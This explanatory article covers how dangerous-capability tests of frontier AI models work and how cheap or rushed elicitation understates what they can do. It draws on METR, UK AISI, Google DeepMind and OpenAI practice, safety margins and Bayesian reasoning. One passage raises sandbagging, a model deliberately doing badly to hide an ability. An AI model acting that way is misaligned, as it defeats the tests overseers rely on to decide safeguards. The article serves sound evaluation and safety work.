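# How cheap or rushed testing understates what AI models can do

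## How a test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities works

AI developers, governments and independent research groups test whether new AI models could help someone cause serious harm. They focus on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems currently available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes industry practice, lists the harms these tests cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI.

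A test of dangerous capabilities usually ends by comparing the model's results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections; otherwise, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back.

A model's test score depends on the model and on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show its full ability, and it takes money, staff time and sometimes permission. If testers do too little of it, which is called under-elicitation, the score will be lower than what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that a specified, greater amount of effort would produce.

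### From a feared harm to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a good example, a test of whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The company worried that a model could make high-impact attacks cheaper to carry out. Its researchers studied ten or more of the worst attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and computer worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The company's threshold, Cyber Uplift Level 1, is the point at which a model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

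Nobody can measure that directly, because the direct test would be an attack. Google DeepMind instead used a set of hard cybersecurity challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does something similar. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a format the institute uses extensively, the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A program can then check whether the model found it.

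A test loses some realism at each step from the feared harm to a task that evaluators can run. Beth Barnes, who founded the research organisation METR, described the process to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Her team starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what the AI would have to do, and then looks for a version that they can code and repeat. To run itself on illicit servers, for example, an AI might have to find criminals willing to rent them out, which evaluators can't let a model do. Barnes thought the most realistic test might be a single task that lasts several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computation. Evaluators cut this down to shorter, cheaper tasks so that they can run more of them.

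A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a practice target, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in repeated steps. The evaluators also set an inference budget, which limits how much computation the model may use in each attempt. They usually measure this budget in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. They run each task several times because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. METR (2024) reported large variation between runs even with the same software and instructions.

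The result also depends on how the evaluators combine those runs, a point made in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt. Its average score is 20%. If the evaluators instead count the challenge as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the model has a 67% chance of passing.

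Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, and none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. That was enough to cross an "alert threshold", an early-warning line that the company sets below the real one. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1, judged it acceptable for release and kept its existing cyber protections in place. The company builds in a safety margin, an allowance for ability that its tests may have missed, and it treats a model as potentially dangerous when it cannot rule out that the model has reached the level. (Google DeepMind has since revised the underlying framework, most recently in April 2026.)

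Unless answers leaked or the challenges were flawed, the 11 successes prove that the model can do what those challenges require. The zero out of 13 is ambiguous on its own, because Gemini 3 Pro may have lacked the ability, or it might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or different instructions.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that preliminary results for its Astra model were too strong to rule out that it had reached this threshold. The company paused some internal work on Astra before it had finished testing.

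According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had decided by September 1 that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a fresh set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led sessions, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Those attacks were proof that Astra could build them, so OpenAI did not need to know whether more effort would have produced better ones. But a developer who wants to establish that a model *cannot* do something needs to know whether more effort would have produced a better result.

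### The techniques of elicitation

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines elicitation experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses nearly the same definition, but adds that evaluators sometimes want to know how a model performs in ordinary use, and should then elicit only that level of performance rather than the upper limit of its abilities. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually aim to find the upper limit.

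The main techniques, with an example of each:

- Prompting: the evaluator tells the model to break a problem into stages before it starts.
- Tools: the evaluator gives the model a command line, so that it can run code and read the error messages.
- Choosing among several answers: the model writes ten solutions and a checking step keeps the best.
- Scaffolding: a program saves notes on what the model has tried and feeds them back to it later in a long task.
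- A larger inference budget: the model may spend ten million tokens on a challenge where it previously had one million.
- Fine-tuning: the evaluator trains the model further on worked examples from the subject of the test.

UK AISI's earlier list of techniques included fine-tuning and breaking through safeguards, but the institute's account of its protocol does not list fine-tuning. Breaking through safeguards matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero however capable the model is. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version without that training.

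A refusal is one example of a spurious failure, a failed attempt with an easily fixed cause. In other examples from METR (2024), a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions, or the model submits its answer without checking it, even though it has most of its budget left. METR warned, based more on experience than on controlled experiments, that such failures can change a score enormously.

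UK AISI wrote its protocol to make elicitation less haphazard. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Over two months, its Science of Evaluations team drew up a common checklist for the institute's research groups. Under the checklist, researchers should establish a baseline, choose their type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They should also find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They then write up what failed so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute has only evolving norms and a working group for the more intuitive parts of the job.

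UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model about as much as training it with five to twenty times as much computation. If that is roughly right, a tester who skips elicitation is in effect measuring a much earlier model than the one being tested.

Testing can also overstate what a model can do. An evaluator who adjusts the prompts until the model passes a particular set of questions has partly fitted the prompts to those questions, so the score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five items for early exploration, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. The Network wrote this guidance for automatically graded question sets but considers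 much of it relevant to tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps.

### Whose ability the test should measure

How much elicitation testers should do depends on who will use the model. UK AISI distinguishes malicious users by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. Heavy elicitation could overstate what a novice with a chat window can get from the model, because an expert's prompts would draw out answers that the novice would never get. UK AISI suggests taking test prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. Google DeepMind reports that in external tests of Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological risks, the model could save time for technically trained users, while less trained users got minimal and sometimes negative benefit.

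A funded team can build its own scaffold, pay for long runs and employ people who recognise a wrong answer. Google DeepMind defines its chemical and biological threshold in terms of attackers with low to medium resources, but most of the dangers it foresees from automated AI research involve well-resourced ones. The same test score could be reassuring about the first group but provide very little evidence about the second.

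Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, can also fine-tune it. This could be a thief, an employee or, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone. METR argues that evaluators should plan for fine-tuning wherever release or theft is plausible. Even when the weights are secure, a popular product has many users trying different approaches, and one of them may find something the testers missed. Outsiders also keep inventing scaffolds and prompting methods after release, so users can become able to do more with the same model.

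The version tested matters for the same reason. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra are for the version it offers through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration. Testing that configuration would have shown what those customers could do with Astra, but it would have been a poor guide to what an attacker with the model's weights could do.

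### Cheap tests and rushed tests

An evaluator can economise in four main ways, and only one of them is simply a matter of money.

| Saving | What the test loses | What the fuller test costs |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Long attempts and many repeats | Machine time |
| Scaffolding | Good tools, memory and error handling | Engineers' time to build and debug software |
| Expert labour | People who can improve prompts, probe the model and diagnose failures | Hours from scarce specialists |
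| Fine-tuning access | Further training to draw out ability or remove refusals | The developer's permission, training data and tight security |

Expert labour is so scarce that UK AISI's specialists usually test each scenario only once when they probe a model by hand. METR described its elicitation procedure as labour-intensive, though it hoped a small, experienced team could complete it within a month. An outside evaluator cannot get fine-tuning access unless the developer agrees, however much money the evaluator has. Fine-tuning also creates a security risk, because the evaluators may end up with a more dangerous model than the one they received.

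A cheap test and a rushed test can go wrong for different reasons. Finding out how a new model behaves takes days or weeks of trying things and reading what went wrong. A researcher with a small budget may come to know a model very well in six months, while a rich institute with only four days can still run it badly, however much computation it buys. Barnes told Filan that merely using the wrong prompt format can make a model look much less intelligent. When METR tested an early version of GPT-4, it had no time to build a good web-browsing tool, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on the model's instructions. METR also had no fine-tuning access, so it had to correct by hand some mistakes that it expected a little training to remove.

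UK AISI designs its experiments and drafts its reports before a model arrives, but its staff can only work out the final prompts, tool set-up and settings once they have access to the model. So when a developer shortens the testing period, this work, called elicitation, is most likely to suffer.

To cope with tight deadlines, UK AISI piloted testing in tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that they capture a model's most advanced abilities. If these tests turn up something concerning or surprising, staff move on to one to two weeks of testing with manual elicitation and some expert probing. The most thorough tier can take several weeks and may include trials with human participants. This is a sensible way to ration expert time, but if under-elicitation makes the light test look unremarkable,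 nothing prompts staff to run a heavier one. The institute says it is an open scientific question how far results from one tier can stand in for those of the next, and where they cannot.

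## The view that cheap tests give false assurance

Some researchers think a weak test of an AI model can be more dangerous than no test. A score reached with little effort is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If a developer mistakes it for an upper limit, it may release a dangerous model without safeguards and stop looking for the danger.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that completing a task proves a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better elicitation could turn the failure into a success. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They cite a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type, then 71% on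 the first attempt after other researchers gave it a new scaffold.

A success is evidence of ability only if it is genuine. A model may have memorised the answers during training, found them in a file on the test computer or tricked the grading program. It may also have been lucky, since random guessing on ten questions with four options each gives five or more right answers about 8% of the time. Evaluators can deal with most of these problems by writing new questions, reading the record of what the model did and repeating the test. Failures are harder to check, because an evaluator can fix every bug they find and still not know what a different approach would have achieved. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out a model's best performance.

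A model's failure on a test would be strong evidence that it lacks an ability if evaluators could put a limit on the elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for human misuse, because evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators may, for example, have a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it, but they lose that advantage if attackers get the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to draw out models' full abilities.

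*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, likewise concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a problem nobody discovered until after the system's release. This was a gap in the system's safeguards rather than a hidden skill, but it shows how easily testers can miss something.

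However, some tasks are so much easier than the feared harm that failing them is reassuring even when the testing was poor. If a model can't do well on a biology quiz, it is hard to see how it could help someone build a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart point out in their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), that this reasoning holds only if causing the harm requires the skill that the easy task measures. It also stops working once models pass the easy tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro did with nearly all of Google DeepMind's first set of challenges, because the reassurance then has to come from harder tasks. Failing a harder task leaves a smaller safety margin, so an elicitation gap matters more.

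### What a pass is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a weak test can establish. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Its test has a 50% chance of finding the capability if the model has it, and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to about 11%.

Among 1,000 such models, for example, 200 would have the capability, and the test would catch 100 of them. Of the 900 models that passed, 100 would be dangerous, which is one in nine, or about 11%. A better test that caught 90% of the dangerous models would miss only 20. Then 820 models would pass, and about 2.4% of them would be dangerous.

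In general, if *p* is the chance of the capability before the test and *d* is the chance that the test detects it when it is there, the chance that remains after a pass is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this formula to three starting points, again with invented numbers and no false alarms.

| Chance before the test | After passing a test that detects 50% | After passing a test that detects 90% |
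|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

When models are far from dangerous, as in the top row, almost any test gives the right answer, so a developer can come to trust a weak test that has never been tried on a dangerous model. Once a model is as likely as not to have the dangerous capability, a negative result on the same test still leaves a one-in-three chance that it does.

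Repeating a weak test adds little assurance if each run misses the capability for the same reason. If two independent tests each detect the capability half the time and both find nothing, the 20% chance falls to about 6%. But if the first test missed the capability because the scaffold lacked a tool the model needed, a second run with the same scaffold will miss it too, and the chance will stay at 11%.

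The developer also has to guess the detection rate, and guessing too high gives false assurance. If it believes its test catches 90% of dangerous models when the true figure is 50%, it will think the remaining risk is 2.4% when it is really more than four times as high.

### Testing the most capable version

One way to raise the detection rate is to test a stronger version of the model than the public will get. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this. The author is a former OpenAI employee, apparently Steven Adler, who Lawfare says led the company's dangerous capabilities testing. He wants developers to train task-specific versions of their models to show how capable the models can become at something dangerous, such as designing a new bioweapon. He argues that companies underestimate the risks their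 models could pose if they don't test these versions.

At the time of the post, only OpenAI had committed to this kind of testing, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was following through. The author thought every leading company should do it, but he proposed intermediate steps for those that were unwilling or unable.

A commenter called Daniel went further. He wrote that his team had helped start dangerous capability testing in 2022, and that he had said then that all of it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning did not eventually become an important part. He recalled that his colleagues agreed and said weaker techniques would do for now. Nearly three years later, he was surprised and sad that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm. His claim was about a whole testing programme that never gets as far as fine-tuning, not about every test without it.

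Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep inventing better scaffolds. The author mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't seem to test even those.

Another worry is that fine-tuning may add new abilities to a model rather than reveal existing ones. A model just trained on thousands of virology papers will probably do better on a virology exam, but its score will be a poor guide to what ordinary customers can get from the version they use. This matters much less if attackers can also fine-tune the model, because they could train it on the same material.

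OpenAI has moved towards matching its tests to the attacker's access. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company aimed to approximate the most that attackers would be likely to get out of a model. It gave fine-tuning as an example of what to do when it plans to release the weights. Adler criticised the new version because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). According to CyberScoop, he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from a commitment.

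Later in 2025, OpenAI did test whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to reach the company's "High" threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations.

OpenAI's approach makes sense as a defense against outside attackers as long as the weights of its other models stay secure. But Adler also wants more fine-tuning in tests because it might reduce sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly. Secure weights don't protect against this, because a model that is hiding an ability could use it without an outsider's help.

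### How a weak test could be worse than none

In the worked example, even the weak test provided some information, since the risk fell from 20% to 11%. The test does harm only if someone relies on it too much. A developer that knew how weak the test was could keep its safeguards in place and would lose only what the test cost.

Whether a weak test is worse than no test depends on what the developer would have done without it. Of the 1,000 imaginary models, 200 are dangerous, and 100 of those pass the test. A cautious developer with no test might put full safeguards on all 1,000, which would leave no dangerous model unprotected. If it adopts the test and removes the safeguards from every model that passes, it will release 100 dangerous models without protection. A hurried developer with no test might release all 1,000 without safeguards, including the 200 dangerous ones. The test would cut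 that number to 100. The "worse than useless" argument therefore depends on developers, or the governments overseeing them, being cautious by default and relaxing when they see a pass. It is much weaker when applied to a company that would have released the model anyway.

After a model passes, evaluators may also stop looking for the danger. Every model covered by the 2025 framework first goes through automated tests. If a model's scores stay below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend "no further action", or it may ask for a deeper investigation.

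In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), another developer promises in-depth tests, with fine-tuning and tools, if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The developer mentions elicitation only for the in-depth tests, so its policy has the same weakness as UK AISI's tiers, where a poor first test can prevent a better one.

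One mistaken pass can also affect later models. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model derived from one already judged to be below the "High" threshold, for instance by fine-tuning, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there was reason to believe that its capabilities had increased significantly. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also carries any mistake in the original judgement over to the new model.

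### Whether developers treat a pass as proof

There is decent evidence that developers have relied on passed tests for assurance that their models are safe. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Lawrence Chan of METR claimed more broadly, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the companies cited such tests as evidence that their models were safe but usually didn't explain why the results showed this. He also thought that the companies were under-eliciting their models' capabilities and that they published too little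 for outsiders to tell how badly.

But a developer can rely on a pass without treating it as proof. In the same framework, OpenAI called any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and said that it took this uncertainty into account. Its early pause of some work on Astra is stronger evidence than that statement, because OpenAI was acting on the uncertainty.

Developers' claims about biology have changed too. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to his review, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped saying their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now said their most powerful models might have them, and relied on blocking harmful outputs and protecting the weights. Those models already have safeguards, so an under-elicited biology test can no longer do much damage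 by excusing the company from adding them. An under-elicited test could still do that damage at a higher threshold, or in a field where the developer still argues that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

In a comment under his own review, Stein-Perlman wondered whether dangerous capability tests matter much. If companies would make the same decisions whatever the results, it makes no difference whether a pass is accurate or misleading.

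The best evidence on whether cheap tests give false assurance would be internal records of release decisions. They could show whether a company dropped planned safeguards after a model passed, whether anyone estimated how much the test might have missed, and whether staff who asked for more testing were turned down because of the result. The company's response when someone later gets a much higher score from a model that passed would also be useful evidence. If it leaves the original finding in place without looking again, it is treating the pass as proof rather than as a provisional result that should be reopened.

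## The view that modest testing with a safety margin is enough

A developer can guard against false assurance without testing a model exhaustively. It can do moderate elicitation, estimate how much higher the model would score with more elicitation, and add that difference to the score as a safety margin. If the total is still below the threshold, the developer treats the model as below it.

METR set out the fullest version of this approach in 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out substantial harmful tasks on its own. METR wanted a test that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars. It thought a developer could reasonably pause a release for a month. Ten tests a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR expected that spending much more would start to strain the smallest frontier developers.

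"Modest" here is relative to the cost of training a frontier model, and a few days of automated questions would fall well short. The protocol also covers only autonomous AI. METR warned that it would miss, for example, a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers.

### METR's protocol, step by step

The evaluators use a practice set of tasks to improve the model's performance and keep a separate set for the final test.

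Evaluators start with basic elicitation. METR asks them to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for it to read all at once. If evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use the highest-scoring one. A new model that follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors needs more work before the test begins.

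The evaluators then run the model on the practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds. Spurious failures are easy to fix. Real failures have no obvious fix, and more effort may or may not help. Trade-offs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on another.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model wrongly claims that it can't use the internet | Fix it wherever it appears, including in the final test, or count the attempt as a success |
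| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then leave any that remain in the final test as failures |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures |

METR's rule lets evaluators count an attempt as a success when the model refused to try. They don't know whether the model would have finished the task, so they can assume that it would have. This can only raise the score, which is the safer direction for a test of dangerous capabilities.

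The evaluators can stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing after they fix the five biggest causes, fixing those five is enough to meet the second condition.

A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to label spurious failures as real ones. METR therefore gives some signs of a spurious failure: an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and the model makes the same mistake repeatedly in the same direction. An outside reviewer can read the records of failed attempts and check the labels. METR also says that evaluators should never choose which attempts to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total score. If excluding or repeating attempts lowers the score significantly, METR treats the drop as evidence of cheating by the testers.

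For the final test, METR sets the inference budget to at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If a programmer would charge $400, for example, the model gets at least $800 of computation. METR accepted that a model that succeeded only at a much higher cost could still be concerning. It chose twice the human cost because a more expensive AI couldn't compete economically with people, and because the agents it had seen made little use of much larger budgets. The second reason was based on agents from 2024, and later models can gain from far more computation.

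The evaluators repeat the test until they are confident that the model is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the model scores 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 52%. The interval includes the threshold, so the evaluators must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as having crossed it. If the average stayed at 44% after a second round, the interval might shrink to between about 38% and just under 50%. The evaluators also have to correct for checking the results between rounds, because they will sometimes stop when the score is low by chance.

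METR saw little point in demanding 99% confidence instead of 95%, because it thought most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place.

To combine the results, METR groups the tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each higher level contains tasks four times as long, up to level 6, where they take 64 to 256 hours. The evaluators add up the model's average success rate at each level to get a total, *L*, and convert it into hours:

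*H* = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model completes all the level 0 tasks, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. The sum of these rates, *L*, is 3.34, which gives a score of about 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the last two rates to 80% and 30%, *L* would rise by 0.5 and the score would double to about 3.4 hours. So a moderate increase in success rates can use up a large safety margin measured in hours.

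Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains the failures. METR also asks them to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what more elicitation, training or time would add. They don't have to prove that no improvement exists, since another team that tried 100 strategies might find one that worked within a week.

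According to METR, if a developer's team spends a month on elicitation and can't get much more out of the model, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere in the field may later make the same gains easy. METR proposed checking the declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the evaluators' projection with how well AI agents later performed.

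When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three kinds or respond to effort as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

The general method is still in use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR has used the method on dozens of models, which is evidence that it is practical, but not that the scores come close to what the models can do.

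### How large the margin should be

After the test, the developer has to adjust the score for whatever the test missed, which requires an estimate of the elicitation gap. METR ran an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 to get a rough estimate.

METR assembled 195 tasks from 12 families, including coding puzzles, server repairs, estimation problems and difficult science questions. It gave each attempt 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. OpenAI's work after the initial training added about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

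METR then tried to improve on the June release. It added better tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the prompts, and had the model propose eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

Elicitation seems to make a huge difference to a raw model but a much smaller one to a model that has already had competent training. METR drew this conclusion tentatively and still expected substantial room for improvement.

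The experiment's weaknesses could have biased its results in either direction. METR picked tasks on which existing agents had some success, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on the raw model, so the first jump may be too large. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't specifically about dangerous capabilities, which may have had more room to improve because OpenAI had probably put less work into them than into ordinary assistance. The models date from 2023, when developers had not yet begun training models to reason at length before answering.

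Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate and a new model scores 30%. The developer adds 6 points for sampling error and 8 points for elicitation, the gain METR got from its own work. The total is 44%, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. If the developer instead adds 26 points for elicitation, METR's figure for the gain from OpenAI's training, the total is 62% and the model fails.

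The measured score is the same both times, so the developer's choice of allowance decides the result. An eight-point allowance might be fair for a finished commercial model that the evaluators have set up well, but it would be far too small for a model that was not trained to use tools or whose scaffold is broken.

The 8-point gain is itself uncertain, because METR gave each of its two success rates a margin of error of 6 points. If these errors were independent, the gain could have been from roughly zero to 16 points, and an allowance of 16 would take the total to 52%, just over the threshold. METR used the same tasks for both agents, so the errors probably weren't independent and the true range may be narrower. But a developer that adds exactly 8 points is still treating a noisy estimate from one model as a constant.

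Another way to size a margin is to express the improvement from elicitation as an equivalent increase in training computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

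In one of their examples, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model chose the best. Together they did better than a version with 175 billion weights that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much computation as training the first, though producing each answer took 200 times as much as before.

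Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. UK AISI cites a similar range, 5 to 20, for elicitation in general, but 20 was not the upper limit in the review by Davidson and colleagues. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

To use such a figure in a margin, the developer has to know how much extra training computation raises scores on its own test. Suppose that every tenfold increase adds 15 points. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 then adds about 10 points, and a gain of 20 adds about 20. In the invented example, the first brings the total to 46%, which passes, and the second brings it to 56%, which fails. The usual range for a single technique therefore includes both passing and failing results.

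Davidson and colleagues didn't have high confidence in their individual estimates. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors may have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques did well. Some of the numbers are absurd, including a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark. A high figure can mean only that extra training barely raises the score on that benchmark. The measure also doesn't work for many scaffolds, because a bare model without tools can't do the tasks at all, however much training it has had. This is a serious limitation for tests of dangerous capabilities, which often use agents.

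Nobody knows how the gains from several techniques add up. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish, so multiplying the separate gains would overestimate the total. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to forecast how much these techniques would add to a model over time, which matters most when someone has stolen or published the model's weights. They found that the existing data were insufficient and called for experiments, including on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

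A developer can also build a margin into the rules for passing a test. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model with an average success rate of 5% could therefore have triggered extra safeguards. This works well for a model that is nearly capable enough and succeeds now and then, but it doesn't help when a missing tool makes the model fail every time.

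### Cheap tests as early screens

A much cheaper test can be enough for a model that is far from a threshold. Full testing is expensive and may reveal little about such a model, because it may score close to zero on the hard tasks however hard the evaluators try. The developer can use easier tasks or lighter elicitation instead, as long as it begins full testing before a model gets close to the threshold.

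The developer has to set the trigger for full testing low enough to allow for how much the light test understates a model's ability. Suppose again that the threshold is a 50% success rate with full elicitation, and that the light test gives scores 25 points lower. A model right at the threshold would then score 25% on the light test, so the trigger can't be higher than 25%. If models also improve by 10 points between tests, the trigger should be 15%.

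These numbers hold only if the gap is always 25 points. If it varies between 15 and 35 points from model to model, the developer has to plan for 35, and the trigger falls to 5%. Nearly every new model might then need full testing, and the light test would save hardly any money. Light tests are most useful when their relationship to the full test is predictable. METR hoped to find cheaper tests with an approximately known relationship to its own, so that evaluators could keep the full version for the highest-stakes situations.

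A fixed, low trigger would partly address the weakness in UK AISI's tiers, because staff would start the heavier tests at a score they had chosen in advance, even if that score looked unremarkable. Google DeepMind's alert threshold has a similar purpose.

Even a screen needs some basic elicitation. In METR's experiment, a test of the raw model would have found a 5% success rate, while the finished product could reach 30%. Off-the-shelf agent software can also understate what a model can do. METR tried two such agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who used one of them without a comparison would have underestimated the model and had no reason to suspect it.

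The developer must also be ready to act when the screening test flags a model, either by running a full test that already exists or by pausing until one does. METR meant its whole 2024 protocol to be an early warning of this kind. It recommended very cautious thresholds because a developer that crossed one could often respond by pausing and designing better tests, which is cheaper than adding safeguards against a danger that may not exist. METR also recognised that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce its preferred result, so METR wanted independent experts to scrutinise them.

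METR suggested a deliberately cautious threshold for its own test. If a model scored below one hour, it seemed unlikely that keeping the model, releasing it or training a successor with up to four times as much computation would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The leading models have since scored well above one hour, so this threshold can no longer be used to clear them. By November 2025, METR's estimate for one OpenAI model was 2 hours 42 minutes, though its later measurements use a different formula, so the hours aren't exactly comparable.

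### Margins in use since 2025

Some developers add a safety margin without quantifying it. OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This precaution makes sense when tests are inconclusive. But outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence has to be before OpenAI takes it, so they can't check whether OpenAI applies the same margin to the next model.

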